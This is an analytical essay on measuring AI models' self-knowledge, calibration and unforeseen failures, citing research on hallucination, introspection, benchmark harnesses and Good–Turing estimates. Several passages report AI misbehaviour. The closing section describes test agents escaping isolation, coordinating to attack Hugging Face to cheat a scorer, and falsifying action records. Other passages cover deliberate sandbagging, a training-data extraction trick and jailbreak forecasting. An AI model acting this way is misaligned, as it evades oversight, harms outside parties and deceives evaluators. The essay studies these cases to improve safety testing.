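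The models probably did not get their high scores by memorising test questions. Artificial Analysis (2025) released 600 of the original questions, so later models could have trained on them. But across 86 models tested on version 1.1, Artificial Analysis found that scores on public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated (0.991) and differed by 0.2 points on average.

Artificial Analysis used to include the index in its overall ranking of models. On the index, a model can make up for extra guessing with extra knowledge. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the ranking now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately, with weights of 10% and 5%. All these results come from a prompt that tells the model to answer only if it is confident. People who use chatbots seldom add such an instruction, and without it the same models may well abstain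 less.

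## Whether the four categories can be measured

A sceptic could accept every result so far and still deny that a model has any definite number of unknown unknowns. The argument has four premises:

1. To place an item in one of the four cells, an evaluator needs a yes/no answer to whether the model knows it.
2. Whether a model answers correctly can change with the wording of the prompt and with random sampling, so there is often no single yes or no.
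3. To decide whether the model knows that it knows, the evaluator has to pick a confidence threshold, and nothing in the model determines which one.
4. An evaluator who has recorded whether each answer was right and how confident the model was can work out all four counts at any threshold, so the counts add no information.

If all this is true, a count such as "this model has 120 unknown unknowns" depends on the evaluator's choices as much as on the model. Evaluators would do better to publish the number of right and wrong answers at each level of confidence.

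### Knowing as a matter of degree

A model's answers to the same question vary, but this makes it unclear whether the model knows the answer only when some attempts are right and others wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn, so all three answers were wrong and the model clearly didn't know, even though its answer changed each time.

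In those cases an evaluator can record how often the model is right instead of a yes or no. "Knows" is then a matter of degree, like "tall". People don't become tall at an exact height, but anyone can measure height, and two people who agree on a cut-off will sort a crowd the same way. The first premise therefore sets a stricter condition than measurement requires.

A sceptic can fairly object that many facts fall on the border between known and unknown. When Gekhman and colleagues graded facts by how reliably a PaLM 2 model recalled them, 40% fell into the two middle grades. Two evaluators with different thresholds for knowing could therefore disagree about a large share of the facts. Each evaluator's count would be correct under their own threshold, but it would mean little if published without that threshold.

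### The effect of moving the threshold

The premise about confidence is harder to answer. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and gives a confidence figure with each answer. An evaluator first counts an answer as confident if the figure is at least 0.8, then recounts with a threshold of 0.6.

| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns (right and confident) | 560 | 665 |
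| Unknown knowns (right and unconfident) | 140 | 35 |
| Known unknowns (wrong and unconfident) | 180 | 135 |
| Unknown unknowns (wrong and confident) | 120 | 165 |
| Known unknowns per unknown unknown | 1.5 | 0.82 |

At the higher threshold, the model seems to recognise most of its ignorance, since it is unconfident about 60% of its wrong answers. At the lower threshold, it seems to recognise less than half. The answers and their confidence figures are the same at both thresholds, but the 150 answers with confidence between 0.6 and 0.8 (105 right and 45 wrong) move to different cells.

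The effect can be far larger. A second model might also get 700 questions right but report a confidence of 0.7 on every answer. At a threshold of 0.8, it would have 700 unknown knowns and 300 known unknowns. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would change the category of every item, giving 700 known knowns and 300 unknown unknowns.

### Thresholds based on the cost of errors

One reply is that people who use a model have to set a threshold anyway, because the model must either answer or abstain. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − c(1 − p), which is above zero when p is above a threshold of c/(1 + c). A penalty of 4 gives a threshold of 0.8, and a penalty of 1.5 gives 0.6. The first model in the example would then score as follows.

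| Policy | Score if c = 4 | Score if c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at 0.8 or above | 560 − 480 = 80 | 560 − 180 = 380 |
| Answer at 0.6 or above | 665 − 660 = 5 | 665 − 247.5 = 417.5 |
| Answer everything | 700 − 1,200 = −500 | 700 − 450 = 250 |

Each threshold gives the higher score under the penalty it was derived from, but the formula guarantees this only if the confidence figures are about right. Of the 150 answers between the two thresholds, 105 were right and 45 were wrong, so they add 105 − 45c points, which is a gain as long as c is below 2.33. If only 50 had been right, they would have added 50 − 100c points, a loss of 100 points at c = 1.5, even though the model's confidence in each answer was above 0.6.

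The right threshold depends on how bad an error is, which somebody has to decide. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold should be 0.8, and the 120 unknown unknowns at that threshold are the wrong answers that users will receive.

The threshold changes again if the model can search. Suppose that with c = 4 a search leads to the right answer 95% of the time and takes time and money worth 0.3 points. Searching is worth 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 − 0.3 = 0.45 points. Answering from memory is worth 5p − 4, which is more than 0.45 only when p is above 0.89. The model should search in all other cases and never abstain. An answer at 0.85 confidence no longer counts as confident, as it did before searching was an option.

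The sceptic seems right that the change of category isn't a fact about the model's knowledge, since the model learned nothing when somebody gave it a search tool. A count of unknown unknowns describes a model in a particular use, with particular trade-offs, and an evaluator who reports one should state the use. The count can still be accurate, much as we can accurately count the patients who need a drug even though that number depends partly on the drug's side effects.

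### Calibration curves and ranking

An evaluator can also describe a model's confidence without choosing a threshold. A calibration curve plots the share of right answers against confidence. The example gives three points on it:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 170 | 35 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 150 | 105 | 70% |
| 0.8 and above | 680 | 560 | 82% |

The middle group looks well calibrated. The top group is calibrated only if its average confidence is close to 0.82, so if the model's confidence there is usually 0.9 or more, it is overconfident. The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. If the average confidence in the three groups is 0.40, 0.70 and 0.92, the gaps are 0.19, 0 and 0.10, and the calibration error is about 0.10.

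A ranking measure instead shows whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual one is AUROC, which researchers also use for probes. It is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong answer, with ties counting half. The example has 700 × 300 = 210,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer is in a higher-confidence group in 114,975 of them and in the same group in 76,650, which gives an AUROC of 0.73. The model that always reports 0.7 has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, although its calibration error is zero.

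Calibration error can change while AUROC stays the same. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained a model to predict whether other models' answers were right, then adjusted its confidence figures using a small set of marked answers. For one Gemma model's answers, the adjustment reduced the calibration error from 0.029 to 0.016 and left AUROC at 0.865. Rescaling confidence doesn't change the order of the answers, but it can move many of them across a fixed threshold. Two models equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones can therefore have very different numbers of unknown unknowns at a threshold of 0.8, and a simple correction may remove the difference.

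AUROC doesn't show where to set the threshold, and its value depends on which questions are asked. Almost any model will score well on a mix of questions about country capitals and strangers' birthdays, because it only has to be less sure about the birthdays.

The curve and the ranking come from the same record of correctness and confidence as the four counts, but they preserve more of its information. The fourth premise is therefore true for categories defined by that record, but false for several others with the same names. The record doesn't include the empty petrol tank that a model never mentioned, or an answer that it would have given under another prompt. To count such cases, an evaluator needs different data as well as a better summary.

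### Rewards for guessing

How confident a model is and how often it declines to answer also depend on what its developers rewarded. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that language models make things up largely because training and testing reward guessing.

Part of Kalai and colleagues' argument concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out if it hasn't seen them. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how often the next fact will be new, a result due to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20% of further birthdays will belong to people the model has never read about. A model that imitates the text well will state birthdays for such people about as often as the text does, and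 will be wrong 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

This bound applies only to a model that is calibrated in a weak sense, meaning roughly that it produces likely-looking texts as often as they occur in its training data. The bound doesn't make invented answers inevitable, because a program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything.

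Later training could teach models to abstain, but most tests discourage it. When wrong answers aren't penalised, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating the penalty in the question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident because a mistake loses three points. An evaluator can then vary the threshold and check whether the model's behaviour changes to match. This test, which they call behavioural calibration, doesn't require any confidence figures from the model.

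*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea on 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, using four leading models of late 2025. All scores are averages per question, and the penalty in the last two columns is one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Score with penalty, no rule stated | Score with penalty, rule stated |
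|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

When the prompt stated no rule, Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% right and, by subtraction, about 30% wrong, so it declined about 33%. When told to guess, it got 46% right. If all of the gain came from questions it had declined, it could have answered more than a quarter of them. Those questions would count as unknown knowns under the first prompt and known knowns under the second. The instruction to guess made almost no difference for the other three models, probably because they were already guessing.

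Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple way to reduce errors: the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Without a stated rule, this lowered all four models' accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the rule stated, it improved every model's score. Scores improved even when there was no penalty for errors, because in that case the model used its second answer to choose a better guess instead of abstaining.

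Other researchers have mostly built on the argument. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends it to reward models, the networks that grade a language model's replies in later training. If a reward model gives higher scores to long, confident replies, the language model learns to produce them whether or not they are true. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that higher accuracy did not come with better calibration or fewer invented answers in several leading models. It also reports that a model with only four billion parameters can be about as well calibrated as the leading ones. These findings fit the view that abstention is a separate skill, which developers could improve by rewarding it.

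The evidence for the incentive to guess is very strong, since the incentive follows from the arithmetic, but the evidence that benchmarks caused today's models to guess is weaker. The experiment shows which methods a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject, but not how developers choose. It also shows that telling a model about a penalty is not enough. When the stated rule was equivalent to a penalty of three points, all four models scored below zero, so fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right, and they would have scored higher by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues could reply that these models were trained on tests without such rules.

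"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes two other limits of its approach. People who use chatbots rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. The division into right, wrong and "I don't know" is also too simple. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a true and helpful reply to the question about Kalai's birthday, but it is neither the answer requested nor an abstention. The four-cell table also has no clear place for an answer that is vague but right.

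### Is confidence a form of self-knowledge?

A model may be well calibrated because it has information about itself, or only because it can recognize hard questions. A teacher can often predict which sums a pupil will get wrong without access to the pupil's mind. If a second model can predict the first model's errors as well as the first model can, the first model's confidence is poor evidence of privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer could not get from the same questions and answers.

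Xiao and colleagues tested this by training two models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict their own success and each other's on exam questions from many subjects. When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen judged even Llama's answers better than Llama did, because knowing more of the material mattered more than having written the answer. When the researchers hid the answers to remove this advantage, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success about as well, with 78.2%.

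In the second comparison, Llama answered 78.3% of such questions correctly, so a rule that always predicted success would have been about as accurate as either model. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether the two models had equal insight into Llama or none. The first comparison doesn't have this problem, though, and Xiao and colleagues report similar patterns in other models and without training.

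Agreement between models can also make an outsider's predictions look better than they should. *Masked by Consensus* reports that similar models succeed or fail together on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe on one model's activations can predict another's success just by detecting whether the first model knows the answer. On full test sets, this hid almost any advantage of using a model's own activations. The advantage of about 5% on factual questions therefore appeared only where the models disagreed, and predictions of every kind were much less accurate on those questions.

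#### Experiments on introspection

Other experiments test whether models can predict or report things about themselves besides their errors. In *Looking Inward* (2024), researchers trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a second model to make the same predictions from records of the first one's behaviour. Every model tested predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did. The result held when the researchers swapped the roles of GPT-4o and Llama 70B, so it can't be due to one of them being more capable. However, *Masked by Consensus* notes that the advantage was often limited to simple tasks and did not reliably carry over to new kinds of task.

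*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers a different explanation. Models differ in their training data and in how they learn, so a model may predict itself better than another model can because it resembles itself more closely. Similarly, a woman may guess her twin sister's restaurant order well because they have similar tastes, without access to her sister's mind. The paper tested models without extra training by asking them whether sentences were grammatical and comparing their replies with the probabilities they gave to those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than other models' replies did, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

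*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, and attributes this to the concepts a model has learned and can draw on. But it denies that the results show any explicit awareness of how the model is processing a question. A model could predict that it will choose the risky option by simulating the choice, without observing anything about itself.

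Reports about internal states raise the same difficulty. A model may correctly report that its last sentence was produced at a high "temperature", a setting that controls how random its sampling is. But any reader could infer this from how strange the sentence is. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore argues that a report counts as introspection only if the model does better than a different model that sees the same prompt and sentence.

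The most direct evidence for privileged access comes from an experiment by Lindsey that the survey describes. Lindsey added a pattern of activations associated with a concept, such as writing in capital letters, while the model handled an unrelated request, then asked whether it noticed anything unusual. In at least some trials, the model named the concept. Because Lindsey changed the activations directly, this is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation between predictions and behaviour. But noticing an added concept is a different task from noticing that one doesn't know a birthday, so a large gap in the evidence remains. The survey fairly describes the overall evidence on privileged access as mixed.

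#### What second-order knowledge requires

The second-order knowledge in the four categories doesn't require privileged access. A student who has learned from his exam results that he is bad at remembering dates knows something about his own ignorance, even though his teacher knows it too. Similarly, a model has a known unknown if it learned during training that it usually gets strangers' birthdays wrong and declines to answer for that reason.

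The source of the confidence matters more when a model's knowledge is unusual. If a company trains a model on thousands of documents about rare beetles, the model will be too cautious about beetles if it bases its confidence on how hard beetle questions usually are. An outsider would also underestimate the model unless it had seen the model's past results. Xiao and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the past successes and failures of eight models. When they used its predictions to decide which of Llama3-70B's answers to accept, they gained 30% more coverage at a 5% error rate than with Llama's own confidence. Llama's confidence hadn't been trained on such records, so the comparison doesn't show that Llama lacks self-knowledge. But a company that only wants fewer wrong answers could reasonably let a second model decide when the first should abstain.

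### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Statisticians often divide uncertainty differently, into epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more information can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much one learns, like the result of a fair coin toss. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with two unfinished sentences about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so a model that is uncertain how to continue lacks knowledge. "Vänern is" has many good continuations, and even a perfect model would spread its probability among them.

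A model's probabilities can look equally spread out in both cases. Nobody has the true distribution of human text to compare them with, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a stand-in. They measured uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ P(token) × log₂ P(token)

Entropy is 0 bits when a model is certain of the next token, 2 bits when it is choosing among four equally likely tokens and 3 bits when there are eight. The main experiment worked like this:

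1. They ran LLaMA 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles created after its training data ended, and kept the tokens where its entropy was between 2 and 3 bits.
2. They ran a model with 30 or 65 billion parameters on the same text. If its entropy was close to zero, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If its entropy was also between 2 and 3 bits, they labelled it "aleatoric-like". They left out the cases in between.
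3. They trained a linear probe to predict the label from the small model's activations alone.

The probe also worked on kinds of text that it had not trained on.

| Test text | AUROC, 30-billion stand-in | AUROC, 65-billion stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Questions and answers from Stack Exchange | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Computer code | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.81 |

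On the Wikipedia text, the small model's entropy alone gave an AUROC of only 0.54, so the probe was using information beyond the amount of uncertainty. But the task was easier than real use because it left out the in-between cases. Including them lowered accuracy with the 65-billion-parameter stand-in from about 85% to about 75%. Results were also weaker for the Pythia models, where a probe trained on Wikipedia reached only 0.67 on code.

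They also tried a method that requires no training, in which the small model is shown a passage, one of its own guesses at the next token, and then the same passage again. The model should tend to copy the guess if it lacks a fact, because it treats the guess as new information, and should be less likely to copy it if it predicts many possible continuations. This gave an AUROC of about 0.7 for LLaMA 7B, but did no better than the entropy baseline for Pythia.

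The labels depend on what the larger model knows. If neither model knows a minor poet's birth year, both are uncertain and the method labels the uncertainty aleatoric-like, although anyone could look the year up. A larger model that knew the year would change the label, even if the small model stayed the same. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their large models are ignorant of many things. The labels also rely on cut-offs in entropy, so the sceptic's objection to thresholds applies. In the version without a gap, moving the cut-off hardly affected the probe's performance, but it would still change the labels of tokens near the boundary.

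This division can't replace the four categories because it doesn't cover confident errors. If a small model is almost certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its entropy is near zero and the experiment excludes the token. The division does split the known unknowns, often in a way that affects what the model should do next. A model that is unsure of last Saturday's lottery numbers should search for them, but searching won't help with next Saturday's because they haven't been drawn yet. If it is unsure because "When is the match?" could refer to several matches, it should ask which one. On short factual questions with a single recorded answer, nearly all uncertainty is epistemic, so the split adds little to a test like SimpleQA. It is more useful for long answers, where a model can be uncertain about wording in one sentence and about a date in the next, and only the date needs checking.

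## The evaluator's ignorance and the model's

An unknown is unknown to somebody, and writers on AI often change who that is without saying so. The engineers' "unk-unks" were unknown to everybody, and so are the answers to SelfAware's unanswerable questions. A confident error is unknown only to the model, because the evaluator who marks it wrong has the right answer.

The evaluator therefore knows about every question in a test of a model's unknown unknowns. She cannot include any of her own unknown unknowns, because identifying one would make it a known unknown. The table below distinguishes the model's ignorance from the evaluator's by separating what a model can do from what its evaluator knows about it.

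| | The evaluator knows | The evaluator does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **The model can do it** | GPT-6 Astra can solve the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3, and testers have watched it do so | GPT-5.6 Sol could solve far more of those games than its first published score suggested |
| **The model cannot do it** | A model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, and the answer key says Canberra | An X-ray classifier scores well on collapsed lungs but has learned to look for something else |

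*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 studies, describes a classifier trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the training images that showed a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors use to treat the condition, and the classifier had learned to detect the drain. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. Until then, anyone who relied on the test score had a false belief about how well the classifier could detect collapsed lungs.

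The table leaves out the model's awareness of its own abilities, which can vary within every cell. A model might correctly report that it could solve a puzzle if it had a better memory, but the evaluator can't tell whether the report is true until someone gives the model that memory and tests it.

### What a score shows about the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score compares how many actions the player and people need. To play, a language model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the game, carries out its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it can still see.

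In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used "compaction" to summarise long records instead of cutting them. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

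An elicitation gap is the difference between what a model achieves in one test and what it achieves under the best elicitation anyone has found. OpenAI has an interest in finding such gaps in its own models' scores, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, has since measured a larger one. Its paper, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports results from two harnesses on games withheld from the public. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction.

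| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 62.7% and 99.9% scores both reflect the test setup as well as the model. The lower score measures how well Astra plays when it has to decide what to write down for later. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage under those conditions. But the lower score can't be a ceiling on Astra's ability to work out these games, since the same model solved nearly all of them when it kept its reasoning.

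Astra's 99.9% is a score for the model and its memory system together. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set this score against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. But TNW's title overstates the harness's role. Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction when it scored 38.3% on the public games, so those features aren't enough on their own to solve the games, and most of the ability must come from Astra itself.

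The best harness for a test depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. Someone comparing models from several companies has good reason to use the Standard harness, because all the models are then tested the same way. Someone who wants to know what a model could do in the hands of a skilled user should try every available harness and take the best result. That result is only a lower limit, because nobody can try every possible harness or every wording of a question.

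One evaluator can also know of an ability that another doesn't. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while still doing well on harmless ones. A developer who did this would know what the model could do, but a regulator who saw only the scores would not.

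### Failures that nobody has listed

Elicitation starts from an ability that somebody thought to test, but the people who write benchmarks can't foresee every danger. Eriksson and colleagues therefore list "unknown unknowns" among nine reasons for caution about benchmarks. In their best example, researchers found in 2023 that asking ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever made it output several megabytes of its training data, a flaw that existing safety tests had missed. Eriksson and colleagues also warn that training a model to be safer in one respect can create new risks in another, which older tests may not cover.

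The criticism is sound, but a handful of striking cases can't show how often benchmarks miss something. It also covers two different situations. In the "poem" case, the trick was new but the type of failure was familiar, because researchers had already extracted training text from earlier language models. Adding more risks to the list would not have helped, since this one was already there.

#### Estimating the share of unseen types

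An evaluator can estimate how often new types of failure will turn up without knowing what they are. Suppose a developer collects 2,000 transcripts of an AI agent's actions and assigns each to one outcome type, such as "finished the task" or "deleted a file it should have kept". Forty types appear exactly once.

1. Pick one of the 2,000 transcripts at random and set it aside.
2. Its type is missing from the other 1,999 only if that type appears exactly once in the whole collection. The chance of this is 40/2,000, or 2%.
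3. If all transcripts come independently from the same source, the next one stands in almost the same relation to the 2,000 as the one set aside does to the other 1,999.

About 2% of further transcripts should therefore show a type that the developer has not yet seen. This is the Good–Turing estimate:

chance that the next transcript shows a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / transcripts

A type with probability p appears exactly once in n + 1 transcripts with probability (n + 1)p(1 − p)ⁿ. Dividing by n + 1 leaves p(1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that the type is absent from the first n transcripts and then appears in the next. Summing over all types gives the identity behind the estimate. *Forking* (2026) states this identity for the possible continuations of a text.

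I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his code-breaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. Kalai and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate how many birthdays are missing from a model's training data.

Most new outcome types may be harmless, so *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) counts only new types of failure. If 15 of the 40 types seen once are failures, the estimate for new failures is 15/2,000, or 0.75%. At that rate, an agent that carries out a million tasks a day would produce about 7,500 such failures on the first day. The estimate doesn't measure how serious these failures would be, which could range from spelling mistakes to deleted databases.

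It is also uncertain. The appendix to the paper on hallucination by Kalai and colleagues quotes a guarantee for N samples. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

With 2,000 transcripts and 95% confidence, the margin is about 11 percentage points, so the guarantee allows any true figure between 0 and 13%. The developer would need about 257,000 transcripts to reduce the margin to one point. But the guarantee has to hold for every possible mixture of types, and the error is usually much smaller. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the estimate closely followed the true value in simulations with two kinds of mixture.

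#### When to stop testing

A developer will probably want to check the estimate repeatedly and release the system once the estimate looks low enough. This makes an ordinary 95% bound unreliable, because the bound has a 5% chance of being wrong at each check. If twenty checks were independent, at least one bound would be wrong 64% of the time. Checks on a growing set of transcripts are not independent, so the true figure is lower. But a developer who stops at the first good result is still likely to stop when the estimate is low by chance.

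Li and colleagues solve this with a bound that holds at every check at once. It works like a bet against the claim that at least 1% of further transcripts would show a new type of failure. In a simple version, a gambler's money grows by 1% after each transcript without a new type of failure and shrinks by 99% after each transcript with one. If the claim is true, she can't expect to make money, and her chance of ever multiplying her stake by twenty is at most 1 in 20. After 302 transcripts in a row without a new type of failure, her money has grown more than twentyfold, so the developer can reject the claim with 95% confidence.

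New failures are common early in testing, so a gambler who started betting at the first transcript would soon go broke. The full method therefore averages over bets of different sizes that start at different times, which requires somewhat more evidence. On records of real coding agents, the method gave tighter bounds than a Good–Turing bound designed for a single check.

#### What the estimate assumes

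All of these figures hold only if the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs the system will receive after release. If the testers are polite volunteers and some later users are criminals, the 2% applies only to users like the testers. Li and colleagues can correct for known differences in the mix of tasks, but not for a use of the system that nobody predicted.

The graders also have to recognise new types of failure. If they put everything odd into a category called "other", only the first new type will add to the count. The opposite mistake is to treat two descriptions of one failure as two types. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) warns that failing to merge such paraphrases inflates the estimate.

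Even perfect graders have to decide how finely to divide failures into types. If they split one frequent failure, "deleted a file", by the kind of file and ten of the new types appear only once, the estimate rises from 2% to 2.5% although the transcripts are the same. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports a similar effect in data from wearable motion sensors. Describing each moment by activity alone gave 14 types. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement gave 78 types and increased the estimated share of situations with too little data. An estimate of unseen failures therefore needs to come with the graders' list of types.

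### Forecasting rare cases of a named behaviour

A developer may instead want to know whether a particular failure that never occurred in a thousand requests will occur in millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a prompt that fails to produce dangerous instructions once may still succeed one time in a million. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Small chances add up over many prompts, so if each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

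The method works as follows:

1. Collect between 100 and 1,000 prompts and measure or estimate the elicitation probability of each.
2. Take the ten highest probabilities and see how quickly they rise towards the top of the ranking.
3. Extend this trend to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

For example, suppose the top 1 in 100 prompts succeeds at least once in 10⁶ attempts, and the top 1 in 1,000 succeeds at least once in 10⁴. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will fall by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The top prompt in 100,000 should therefore succeed about 1.7% of the time, although no prompt in the original thousand came close to that rate. This pattern, a straight line on suitably scaled axes, follows from statistical theory about extreme values under fairly general conditions.

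Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts. The results are encouraging for such a small sample, but a developer deciding whether to release a model should allow for a wide margin of error.

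Like the Good–Turing estimate, the forecasts assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. They also need a rule for deciding whether each output shows the behaviour. Somebody has to name the behaviour before writing that rule, so the method covers rare cases of known types of failure. A forecast about chemical instructions can't be used to predict whether the model will delete a customer's backups. The Good–Turing total can include deleted backups even if nobody has thought of them, but it doesn't identify which failures it includes.

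### Was the Hugging Face attack an unknown unknown?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could cheat it. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

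Whether this was an unknown unknown depends on how one describes it.

| Description | Had anyone foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| An agent does something it has no permission to do | Yes: preventing this is a common reason to isolate agents during tests |
| An agent cheats on a test | Yes: there were already public examples |
| Hundreds of supposedly isolated agents organise to cheat and attack an outside company | It surprised at least one expert who investigated it |
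| These agents take these exact steps in this order | No, but nobody foresees any event in this much detail |

Researchers had foreseen unauthorised action as a type of failure. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues forecast how often models would choose to seek power or copy themselves elsewhere, though only in multiple-choice questions. Under the first description, the attack was a rare case of a known type, and whether it would happen in a given test was a known unknown. Under the last description, every failure in history counts as an unknown unknown, so the label is useless.

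To choose a level of detail between these extremes, Li and colleagues suggest that developers count a failure as new if their existing safeguards would not have dealt with it. The attack was new by this standard, because the agents got around the isolation that was supposed to contain them. The rule is practical, since developers can use it to decide when something needs fixing. But a failure that everybody foresaw and nobody prevented would also count as new, even though it was not an unknown unknown.

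In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists what she got wrong. She had not expected the number of agents, the amount of messaging between them, their interest in the scorer, their willingness to risk failing their own tasks to help others, or their efforts to alter the records of their actions. She was mostly mistaken rather than unaware. She knew that an attack had taken place and had explanations for it, for instance that the agents wanted to steal the answers, and the evidence proved some of these wrong. Her list is good evidence that an expert can misjudge such an event, but it doesn't show what OpenAI's staff had considered beforehand.

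Platformer quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz as saying that readers would have dismissed the same events in a story as "too on the nose". If he is right, people had thought of the possibility but misjudged its probability because it seemed too neat. That error needs a different remedy from leaving a risk off the list.

The attack also shows how the assumptions behind a Good–Turing estimate can fail. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained false records of an agent's actions, mostly in what looked like small tests. A grader who relied on such a transcript could assign it to the wrong type. The agents also shared ideas and recruited one another, so they were not independent. When hundreds of agents copy a new kind of failure, it appears in hundreds of transcripts and adds nothing to the number of types seen once. The estimate would then be low even if another group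 of agents, left to organise itself, would do something that nobody had seen before.
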